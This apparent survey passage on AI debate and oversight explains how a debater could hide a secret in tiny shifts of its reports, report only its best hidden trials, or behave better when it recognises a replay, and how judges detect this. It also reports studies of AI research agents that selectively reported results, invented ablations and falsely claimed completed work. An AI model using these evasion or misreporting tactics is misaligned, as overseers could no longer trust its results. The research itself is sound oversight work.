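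A debater can convey a secret, such as a yes-or-no fact about the bridge, by shifting every report slightly upwards for yes and slightly downwards for no. If the shift Δ is smaller than 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent has almost no chance of a successful challenge, and the debater's chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. Until most of the secret has been revealed, the information the reports give about it grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps.

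At the smallest *d*, the permitted shift is under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps. The attack therefore looks impractical for a debate of a few rounds in ordinary language. But a debater who chooses excerpts has far more freedom than one who makes small changes to probabilities, and ten well-chosen runs could point to the contractor at once.

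As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, while a constant shift does not, so the judge can detect shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*), or 1/(16*d*) with a window of 256 steps. A debater that reports honestly on a true claim then still wins at least 60% of the time, and one that maintains a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more steps, and smaller shifts still go undetected. The proof covers only a constant shift, so a debater that varied the shift's direction in a prearranged pattern might escape detection.

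In a debate over a log, the judge could draw the example runs at random from the 27 false reports. B could not then choose which contractors appear, and if one contractor's tasks dominated the draw, that would be evidence about the log.

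## Experiments that were run and never reported

Drawing runs at random from a log stops Debater A from choosing which runs the judge sees, but A can still choose which log to bring. Suppose the training change has no effect, so 30% of runs end in a false report with or without it. A compares 100 runs with the change and 100 without, and tests for a drop at the 5% significance level, which a useless change passes one time in 20. If A repeats the whole comparison 20 times, the probability that at least one passes is

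1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Debater A then shows the judge the complete log of the comparison with the largest drop, which will be about 12 percentage points on average. The log passes every check on its contents, and a random sample of its runs gives roughly the rate that A claims. The other 19 comparisons are undisclosed trials, which Debater B can't find in that log.

A judge who knew about all 20 comparisons could require each one to pass at the stricter 0.25% level, which would bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But the judge can't set that level without knowing how many comparisons A made.

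Reporting only the best result exaggerates an effect most when the experiments are small. In the original example, the true rate with the change was 27% and A claimed 10%. About one in 40,000 batches of 100 runs would contain ten or fewer false reports. But about one in 16 batches of 20 runs would contain two or fewer, so if A runs 20 of these small batches, it has a 73% chance of finding at least one with a rate of 10% or lower. Requiring large experiments therefore limits how far A can inflate an effect. It doesn't reduce the 64% chance that a useless change passes at least one of 20 tests, because such a change passes a 5% test equally often at any sample size.

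None of this requires an intention to mislead. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), AI agents searched for good settings for a network that solves a physics equation. One configuration stood out because it kept a physical quantity almost constant, as the physics requires. The researchers then trained the same configuration ten more times, and all ten runs had a larger error than the original. The first result had been lucky, although the configuration was still more than 100 times better than the starting point on average.

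### How often AI research agents select results

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data with no true effects. A valid test would find a significant effect 5% of the time. When the prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", the agents reported a significant effect between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%.

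The agents sometimes corrected their results for the number of analyses they had tried. This did not make the results valid, because the agents' choice of which analyses to count also depended on the data.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked at how two automated research systems choose which experiment to report. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have learned it from the internet. They took five experiments from each project's logs, ranked from best to worst. They reversed the scores on the test data, which researchers normally hold back for a final check, and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test data when selecting would have made the same choices as before.

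| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best one, original scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best one, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst one, original scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst one, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems picked experiments partly for their scores on the test data, which inflates the reported result. In some runs the systems also used only part of the supplied data, or made up new data, without mentioning this in the paper. Luo and colleagues did not find deliberate misuse, such as training on the test data or reporting only whichever of two measures looked better.

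Other studies found less selection. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then read the agents' logs and code. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected cherry-picking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and wrote up negative results. But one of the expert reviewers thought the results came from "post hoc choices", so an agent can disclose everything and still choose its methods after seeing the data.

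*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times on a question about immigration and social policy. Prompting the agents with an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas biased human analysts had shifted their estimates on the same data.

The instructions may explain much of the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, while the other two studies set a question to answer. A debater's task is like the request for a compelling finding, because the debater is assigned an answer and gains by making the case for it look strong.

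### Misreported and invented results

Agents also report work they did not do. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, and GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. The newest agents did much better. GPT-6 Astra had one such submission out of 15, Claude Opus 5.5 had two and GPT-5.6 Sol had four, while the other six agents each had between 9 and 12.

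GPT-6 Astra's low count should be treated with some caution because its own work was among the submissions it judged. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 also judge 30 of the submissions. Claude ranked the groups of agents in the same order as GPT-6 Astra but passed twice as many submissions on research integrity.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced numbers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A tool that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers. The quote-matching software from the story debates would have the same weakness, because it would mark "10 false reports" as verified even if the phrase came from another experiment's log.

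They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. Of the 85 numbers it certified, human readers could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. A judge who treated "not certified" as "false" would wrongly reject many honest claims.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a case closer to debate. When an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results did not stop this unless it also received enough real ones. Opponents in a debate often complain about missing evidence, so training debaters to answer such complaints could encourage fabrication.

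An agent may also believe a false result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents interpreted as improvements had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. On a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. A debater that makes this mistake will defend its claim sincerely, so its manner and activations may show no sign of dishonesty.

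### Whether the judge can allow for hidden trials

If the judge knows how many trials A ran, the evidence can be more informative when A selects which results to report. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large set with the same number of results drawn at random. Which are more informative to a decision maker depends on how the data vary, and the highest results are more informative when the variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

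One random comparison has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of the 20 comparisons overstates the drop by 12.1 points on average, and the overstatement is typically within 3.4 points of that average. A judge who knows that A picked the best of 20 can therefore subtract 12.1 points and get a more accurate estimate than one random comparison would give. Seeing all 20 would reduce the error to about 1.4 points.

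To make this correction accurately, the judge needs to know how many experiments A ran. If the judge thinks A picked the best of five, it will subtract only 7.5 points and conclude that a useless change reduced false reports by 4 to 5 points.

The judge might instead work out how many trials A would have run. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a sender who can choose which genuine results to show and whose research effort the receiver cannot see. In equilibrium the sender discloses everything but does more research than if the receiver could watch, and is worse off for it. Much as in Milgrom's argument about silence, a receiver who expects ten results and sees eight assumes the other two were bad, so the sender might as well show them. If the receiver expected fewer, the sender would secretly run extra trials and drop the worst, so the expected number rises until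 further trials are not worth running.

Henry also finds that requiring full disclosure can do harm, because it removes the reason for the extra research, which may be useful to society. In other cases he identifies, the sender does withhold evidence, which makes a disclosure rule more attractive.

The time and money needed to run more trials can also help the judge. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who runs tests one after another in private and can hide unfavorable results. If the tests are accurate enough, the sender can still persuade the receiver by showing enough favorable results.

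Suppose each test favours the correct side 90% of the time, and a debater finds it worthwhile to run up to 50 tests to win. The judge asks for six favourable tests. A debater on the correct side needs to run about 7 tests to get them, while one on the wrong side needs about 60 and does better to give up. But if the debate has room for only three results, the wrong side needs 30 tests and will run them. The judge must also ask for more favourable results when tests are easier to run. If winning were worth running 50,000 tests, the judge would have to ask for more than 5,000 favourable results, and an AI debater running short simulations might well be in that position.

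In some models, the receiver is better informed when the sender experiments in private than when the receiver can see every experiment. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find this in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, where the sender can use earlier results to design each new experiment. They also find that the sender persuades less often when it experiments in private. A receiver who suspects hidden trials presumably demands stronger evidence.

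Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, considers an agent who tests whether a product is safe and a decision maker with a higher safety standard. The agent gains from hiding its tests only if the decision maker is already inclined to keep the product on the market, and in some of these cases both are better off. Herresthal explains in the 2020 version that when the tests are visible, the agent may stop early for strategic reasons, even though further tests could have benefited both sides.

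These results are a weak basis for trusting a debater. In Herresthal's model, the agent and decision maker would agree on the right choice if they knew the facts, but a debater wants to win whatever the facts are. The models also assume that the receiver reasons correctly about results it has not seen. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people sent genuine evidence chosen from a larger pool. The theory predicted the main patterns well, but in the 2024 version Farina and colleagues report that some receivers partly ignored the fact that the senders had chosen what to show.

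### What silence means when A may have no evidence

Milgrom's argument fails if A may have no result to show, for example because its run crashed. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that under this kind of uncertainty, people with bad news can stay silent and pass for people with no news.

Suppose the two answers are equally likely. With probability *q*, A holds evidence that settles the question, and A shows it only if it supports A's answer. If A's answer is true, A is silent with probability 1 − *q*. If A's answer is false, A is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in A's answer after silence should be

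(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.8 this is 17%. It falls to zero only when A is certain to hold evidence.

Now suppose that B independently holds decisive evidence with probability *r* and also shows it only if it helps. If A's answer is true, both debaters are silent with probability 1 − *q*, since B has nothing it wants to show. If B's answer is true, both are silent with probability 1 − *r*. After silence from both sides, the belief in A's answer becomes

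(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)).

The table compares a judge who uses these formulas with one who learns nothing from silence and tosses a coin.

| Chance that A holds evidence | Chance that B holds evidence | Belief in A after silence | Accuracy of a judge who interprets silence | Accuracy of a judge who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 75% | 63% |
| 80% | 0% | 17% | 90% | 70% |
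| 80% | 50% | 29% | 90% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 95% | 80% | 98% | 94% |

A judge who interprets silence correctly is no more accurate with B's evidence unless B is more likely than A to have some. If only A can have evidence, this judge rules for B whenever A is silent, and is wrong only when A is right but has no evidence. If both are equally likely to have evidence, the judge is wrong just as often, but its mistakes are split equally between the two sides.

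The judge who tosses a coin gains much more, from 70% to 90%. Real judges are probably somewhere between the two, since interpreting silence correctly requires an estimate of *q*, and neither a person nor a model has an obvious way to get one. A also has an incentive to make *q* look small, for example by describing how often its runs crash.

If both debaters stay silent, the formula favours the one less likely to hold evidence. Hyun Song Shin analysed this two-sided problem in 1994 as a question of which party should bear the burden of proof. If only debater A could have run the experiment, the burden should fall on A. This penalises an honest debater whose experiment crashed.

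Being able to stay silent can also affect which experiment A runs. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) considers a sender who designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and who can pretend it produced none when it did. When tests are unreliable, the sender chooses one that shows only whether quality is above or below a threshold. A might likewise test only whether the training change "met the target", and the judge would never learn the size of the drop.

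### Putting every trial on record

Medical researchers register a trial before collecting data, so that they cannot change the hypothesis afterwards. A debater could do the same by stating in advance the tasks, the number of runs and the definition of a false report. If A registered 20 comparisons and reported only one, a public registry would also show that, and the judge could then apply the stricter test.

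Registration works badly when experiments are quick. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run an analysis with an existing language model immediately and as often as they like, then register the version that worked. It proposes registering an analysis for a model that does not exist yet. A judge could do something similar by choosing the test tasks after debater A has registered its method. A could still rehearse on similar tasks, but its result on the new ones would not be the best of 20 attempts.

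**Logs kept by the computing platform** do not depend on A's cooperation. If the platform records every job, A cannot leave out the 19 disappointing comparisons. But A can still run them elsewhere, label them as debugging, or put several trials into one job. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a mixed case like this, in which the receiver sees the sender's first experiment but learns of later ones only if the sender discloses them. A platform log also shows only that the code ran, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that code can run successfully while carrying out the wrong algorithm.

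A commitment stops debater A from altering a log after submitting its fingerprint, but not from falsifying the log beforehand. Debater A could also submit fingerprints for 20 logs and reveal only the best log. A single fingerprint covering all the logs, numbered in order, would expose a missing log, as long as the platform, not A, computes it.

**Giving B all of A's records** before the debate makes the other remedies much more useful. The judge has no time to read thousands of jobs, but B has a reason to search them. In the example, B could find the other 19 comparisons and show that the average drop across all 20 was close to zero. The judge would then only need to check that those jobs exist and test the same question. The judge no longer has to interpret A's silence, because B can show whatever A leaves out.

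B may not be able to search all of A's experiments. If A ran a trial on another machine, B can't search for it, and couldn't prove to the judge that it took place even if A's activations revealed it. A could also hide important experiments among thousands of irrelevant ones, so B needs good search tools and enough time.

Replaying the agent can also detect selection, at least when the agent chose among analyses of one dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and run it again on many smaller samples from the data. They then divide how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it picks that analysis overall. A ratio of 1 means the results did not influence the choice. GPT-6-Luna had a ratio of 2.42 in one application, although it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. At that ratio, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07 after correction,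 which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

In simulations, the correction brought the false alarm rate close to 5%. The correction assumes that the agent behaves consistently and describes its analysis accurately. A debater trained to win might recognise a replay and behave better during it. Replaying also cannot reveal experiments that A ran earlier and kept out of the dataset.

### How much code and logs help a reviewer

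Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer could spot four kinds of flaw, including undisclosed selection. They prepared 200 research projects for each flaw, half of them with the flaw, and inserted the rarer flaws by hand. The reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given either the finished paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four flaws | 51% | 74% |
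| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Accuracy on undisclosed selection | 54% | 70% |
| Undisclosed selection detected | 32% | 67% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did no better than chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that in a 2026 version of the study, accuracy was 54% with the paper alone and 82% with the records.

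Access to the records clearly helps, but false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one project in ten has a given flaw. At the 2025 detection rates, out of every 1,000 projects, the reviewer would flag 78 flawed ones and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. Even with the records, undisclosed selection was the hardest flaw to judge, and the reviewer missed a third of the cases.

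Reviewers can make mistakes even when they have the records. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project whose organisers withdrew their claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In another study, agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes copied the number from the paper. An advantage of debate is that A can answer a mistaken accusation before the judge decides.

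Luo and colleagues also gave their reviewer accurate logs, and they note that their method may miss misuse that is never logged. Unlike the two research systems, a debater that expects an audit has a reason to keep its selection of results out of the log.

### Measurements that nobody can repeat

Some evidence comes from events that are hard to repeat. Suppose a developer gave the changed agent to real users for one week, and A says that the rate of false reports fell from 30% to 10%. The users, their tasks and the software around the agent have all changed since then. A laboratory measurement can be just as hard to repeat if it used up the only sample.

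The platform or instrument can sign its records with a secret key, so that the judge can tell where a record came from and whether anybody has altered it. A signature does not make the measurement sound. If a fault stopped the software from recognising half of the false reports that week, the platform would sign the wrong total, just as a badly calibrated instrument would sign wrong readings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly warn that their checker can show that a number matches the recorded files, but not that the experiment behind it was any good.

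B can still challenge a measurement of this kind by asking for calibration records, looking for the same error in measurements whose true value is known, or pointing out what else should have happened if A were right. For example, if false reports fell by two-thirds, user complaints should probably have fallen too. B needs access to the surrounding data to do this, and the judge may have to leave the question open.

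Most of the useful precautions have to be taken in advance. The developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version, which gives the judge a fair comparison from the same week. A laboratory can divide the sample and give half to B. A third party can hold back part of the data until A has committed to its analysis and made its claim.

Improvements can look much smaller on held-back data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using data from one year. The gains were two-thirds smaller when the researchers tested the improved versions on a later year's data.

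## Code and experiments the judge can rerun

Debater A computed its figure of 10% from a log. If A gives the judge the log and the script, the judge can run the script and check whether it prints 10%. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a plan written when debate experiments with language models were just beginning, requires debaters to support factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run to check its output. Under this plan, a judge who has not received a fully satisfactory case should stay at 50–50, even if one debater argued better.

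Code also helps Debater B. When only A held the evidence, B had no figure to compare with A's. With the script and the log, B can rerun the analysis, change parts of it and tell the judge where A's account is wrong.

If a script takes a second, the judge can run it. But an analysis may take weeks on hardware the judge does not have. The judge can then run only a small part of it, and needs the debaters to find the part that matters.

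### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the script goes through the runs in order. For each run, it compares the number of tests the agent claimed to have passed with the number the recording software counted, and adds 1 to a total if the claim is higher. A and B agree on the script and the data, but over eight runs A reports a total of 1 and B reports a total of 3.

| Run | Passes claimed | Passes recorded | Running total, according to A | Running total, according to B |
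|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 3 |

The judge does not have to read the whole table, because the repeated halving that exposes a false count also works on the steps of a computation. The judge asks both debaters for the total after run 4, and both answer 1. For the total after run 6, A answers 1 and B answers 2. They again answer 1 and 2 for the total after run 5, so they first disagree at run 5. The judge carries out only that step. Since 15 is more than 13, the total rises from 1 to 2, and B wins.

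A cannot avoid being caught by inventing different totals. If A had admitted to a total of 2 after run 5, the search would have ended at run 6, where A would have to claim that the total fell from 2 to 1. At every stage, the debaters agree on the start of the remaining stretch of computation but dispute its end. The search takes only 20 questions for a computation of a million steps.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, turned this idea into a general method. A client gives the same program to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. Canetti and his colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers and found it practical.

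In a real program, a running total is not enough to describe where the computation has got to. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) sets out the general version. The state *S* contains everything in the machine's memory and registers, and a function called STEP carries out one instruction, so that

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = STEP(*S*ᵢ).

The state is too large to send, so each server sends a short fingerprint of it. To make the fingerprint, the server builds a Merkle tree, hashing each word of memory, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one is left. At the disputed step, the judge needs only the few words that the instruction reads or writes, along with the hashes that link each word to the agreed fingerprint. For a memory of a billion words, that is about 30 hashes for each word the judge checks.

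The judge saves work by shifting it to B, which has to repeat A's whole computation to find where the two diverge. This at least doubles the total computation. The guarantee also disappears if both servers are dishonest. In a debate, B is supposed to be honest because it wants to win, and there is some practical support for this. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that a commercial application already uses a protocol of this kind to give competing parties a reason to be truthful.

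### Disputes about training a model

Training a model is often an AI researcher's largest computation. A could use a cryptographic proof to show that it trained the model as it claims, without any opponent. But *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. For a network with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

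Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. Their method narrows a dispute in two phases, the first of which finds the training step at which the two trainers diverged. The state includes all of the model's weights, and hashing it takes around 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is too slow to do after every step. The trainers instead save a few checkpoints during training. If they disagree, they rerun the stretch between the last checkpoint they agree on and the next one, saving more checkpoints as they go, and repeat this on shorter stretches until they find the step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a trainer reruns less than 6% of the training. With 100, it reruns less than 1.1%, but has to store a few terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model.

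In the second phase, the referee narrows the dispute to one operation within the disputed step, which consists of many operations such as matrix multiplications. The trainers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If one trainer used the wrong operation, the referee can tell from the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle tree shows which input belongs to the agreed state. If they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, the referee has to compute that single operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

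In the training example, this could settle whether A trained the agent with the change it described, but it would not show how often the agent files false reports.

### When honest debaters get different outputs

All of this assumes that two honest parties who run the same program get exactly the same result, but on modern hardware they often do not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors split long sums between thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor split them differently.

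A rounding difference between processors can change which word a language model writes next, and the rest of an agent's run may change as a result. Two honest debaters with different processors would then send different fingerprints, and the search would end at a step where one of them loses because of its hardware.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of the additions. In their tests, running or training a model took 58% to 374% longer with the library, and the slowdowns were smallest for a 1-billion-parameter model on a large-memory processor. The library worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single processor on each side. Developers usually train large models on many processors, often with lower precision, so these limits would have excluded most frontier training in 2025.

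A method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh computes at higher precision and records some of the rounding decisions for the other party to follow. It adds only 20% to 40% to the training time, but produces 18 megabytes of records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Arun and colleagues object that errors can still, in principle, affect the digits that matter.

The judge could instead ignore small numerical differences, but A could then make small false adjustments at every step, and these might add up to a large one.

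When an experiment uses randomness deliberately, the software usually takes its random choices from a seed, a starting number that fixes every later draw. If A discloses the seed, the judge can reproduce A's runs exactly. This shows that A did not invent the result, but not that the result is typical, because A could have tried 20 seeds and disclosed only the one that gave the result it wanted. To learn how often the agent files false reports, the judge needs new runs with seeds that A did not choose.

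### A protocol for noisy experiments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contains a protocol for computations whose steps may query an oracle, a source of yes-or-no answers such as a human judgement, a sensor or a repeatable experiment. The answers are random, so repeating a question may produce a different one. Debater A claims that the whole computation ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Debater B disputes this. They go through the computation one step at a time.

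1. A states the probability *p* that the next answer is yes, given the earlier answers that bear on it.
2. Each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, which leaves a number *z*.
3. A records "yes" as the next answer if *z* is at most *p*, and "no" otherwise.
4. B accepts the step or challenges it. If B never challenges, the last recorded answer decides the debate.
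5. If B challenges, the debate stops. The judge puts the disputed question to the oracle *r* times and works out the share of yes answers. A loses if this share differs from *p* by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise.

The numbers *r* and *d* set the precision of the check. In step 2, the debaters make the random draw jointly, which stops A from choosing convenient random outcomes. They could also use this kind of draw to pick runs from a log.

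The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Debater A might state a 75% probability that a person would find a certain study flawed. If debater B challenges this, the judge puts the question to human raters, and A wins if close to 75% of them judge the study flawed.

The protocol works only if the judge can query the same oracle as the debaters. It does not rely on debaters to report the oracle's answers honestly, so the judge's own queries are the only protection against an invented probability. If A ran its agent on a system the judge cannot use, the judge cannot carry out step 5, and A can state any probability it likes.

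Access to a similar oracle may not be enough. Suppose debater A tested a version of the agent that files false reports 10% of the time, but the judge tests a newer version that does so 20% of the time. A would lose even though it reported its result truthfully. Before the debate starts, the debaters and the judge should therefore agree on the version, the tasks and the definition of a false report. Some experiments, such as a week of use by real customers, cannot be repeated.

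The paper also leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. If human raters consistently misjudge a certain kind of flaw, asking more raters only makes the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

### How many fresh runs the judge needs

The precision of the check depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every probability in the computation is off by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K*δ. An average over many people is not very sensitive, because a few small errors barely move it. An exclusive-or, as in feature debate, is so sensitive that small errors make its result meaningless.

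The proof sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and *r* to 192*d*² log 100. The logarithm is the natural one, because the proof bounds the chance of a bad estimate by 2*e*^(−*r*/(192*d*²)), which this choice of *r* brings down to 2%. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge needs

*r* = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million samples.

For *K* = 2 it needs four times as many.

The number is so large because the judge has to detect very small errors. At *K* = 1, A loses if its probability differs from the judge's estimate by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The honest debater needs even more samples than the judge to state its probabilities accurately enough. It draws 192*d*² ln(100*T*) samples at each of the *T* steps, or about 40 million per step in a 100-step computation. The paper assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements well enough to do this without asking anybody, but a debater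 that has to run real experiments cannot replace them with predictions.

All these samples guarantee the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning. The judge can raise this by repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict, but reaching 99% takes about 130 debates.

The constants in the proof are larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that about 3.3 million samples are enough to give the judge's estimate the same accuracy. The researchers also used a computer proof assistant to check a version of the theorem with different constants from those in the paper.

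A judge who wants to know a single rate needs far less. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate is within *s* of the true rate with probability at least 1 − α after

*n* = ln(2/α) / (2*s*²)

runs. To get within 10 percentage points with 99% confidence, *s* is 0.1 and α is 0.01, so *n* is about 265. In the training example, 265 fresh runs would distinguish a rate of 27% from one of 10% with an error rate of about one in a thousand. If each run takes a minute and the judge does one at a time, 265 runs take less than four and a half hours, while 19.9 million take 38 years.

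A small number of runs can also be enough when a claim depends on many experiments. Suppose A reports the false-report rates of 40 different agents. B picks the rate it considers most wrong, and the judge runs only that agent, 265 times. A loses if the judge's estimate differs from A's figure by more than 10 percentage points. Without B's help, the judge would need 10,600 runs to test all 40 agents 265 times each.

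However, A can now safely shift every rate by a few points. This hardly matters if A claims that at least one agent files false reports more than half the time and that agent's true rate is 80%, but it matters a great deal if A claims that the average rate fell by 3 points. The judge should therefore work out how small an error would overturn the conclusion before deciding how many runs to do.

### Checking claims about data

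Some claims cover so many cases that nobody could test them all. For example, debaters A and B might each promote a different model for predicting how proteins interact, and the judge has to choose the more accurate one. Testing even one prediction can require synthesising and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope.

A judge working alone needs on the order of 1/η² experiments to measure an error rate to within η. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff showed how a single untrusted helper can do most of this work. In Canetti and colleagues' summary of the result, the helper runs the 1/η² experiments and reports what it found, and the judge checks the reports against about 1/η results of its own that the helper does not know about. Ignoring constant factors, the judge needs 100 results instead of 10,000 for a precision of one percentage point.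 If the helper falsified 1% of its reports, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 the judge can check was false.

Canetti and colleagues show that a judge with two opposed debaters needs to run at most one experiment, however precise the comparison has to be. The judge draws a random set of proteins and sends the list to both debaters, who each run all the experiments and report the results. If every result matches, the judge accepts them. If any differ, the judge runs one of the disputed experiments and from then on uses only the results of the debater that was right.

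The guarantee assumes that one debater is honest throughout. If A lies about one protein and B about another, a single experiment exposes only one debater, and the judge then trusts all of the other's results. Canetti and colleagues suggest large rewards for exposing an inconsistency and harsh penalties for being caught in one, which should make both debaters careful.

Noise is also a problem, because two honest laboratories will sometimes get different results for the same protein by chance, and the judge would then discard one laboratory's data. For noisy experiments, the debaters would have to report rates, and the judge would have to repeat the disputed experiment many times.

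The judge must also be able to choose which experiment to run. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge who receives only random examples with their correct answers needs at least about 1/η of them, even with two debaters. A dishonest debater can claim that the worse model is perfect, and nobody can refute this until the judge receives an example that the model gets wrong. A judge with access to the laboratory can test such an example as soon as B names it.

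One debater is sometimes enough. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe earlier results on checking computations that rely on an oracle. In general, a judge with only one expert cannot check such a computation quickly. Debate avoids this limit by assuming an honest opponent. But one expert is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For instance, if a conclusion would hold even if 5% of the runs were wrong, a judge who repeats 59 randomly chosen runs has a 95% chance of noticing when more than 5% are wrong. This again assumes that a repeated run gives the same result.

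### A correct number and a wrong conclusion

Rerunning a script confirms what number it produces, but that number may still not support A's claim. Suppose 40 of the 100 runs with the training change timed out, and A's script leaves them out. Those 40 runs contain 21 of the 27 false reports. The other 60 contain 6, so the script prints 10% both when A runs it and when the judge does. If B disputed the output, the search for a faulty step would find none, and A would win.

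B has to attack the choice to leave out those runs, and the code makes this easier. B can delete the line that excludes them and ask the judge to rerun the script, which now prints 27%. The judge learns that the whole effect depends on that one choice, which it might have missed in a written summary.

The judge still has to decide whether the exclusion was reasonable. A might argue that a timed-out run is not evidence about the agent's honesty. Computation can't settle this, but it is a much smaller question than whether the training change works, and a person can answer it without seeing the runs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* handles such questions by treating human judgement as another oracle. A debater can propose its own plan for the analysis and justify each part, and the opponent can challenge any part of the justification as it would a measurement. Committing to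 the script before anyone collected the data would also have prevented A from choosing the exclusion for its effect on the result.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

B found the exclusion because the script was short. A long analysis may contain thousands of modelling choices, and B may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which choice is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* calls this the obfuscated argument problem, a term from work by Barnes and Christiano. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one could refute only with an impossibly long search.

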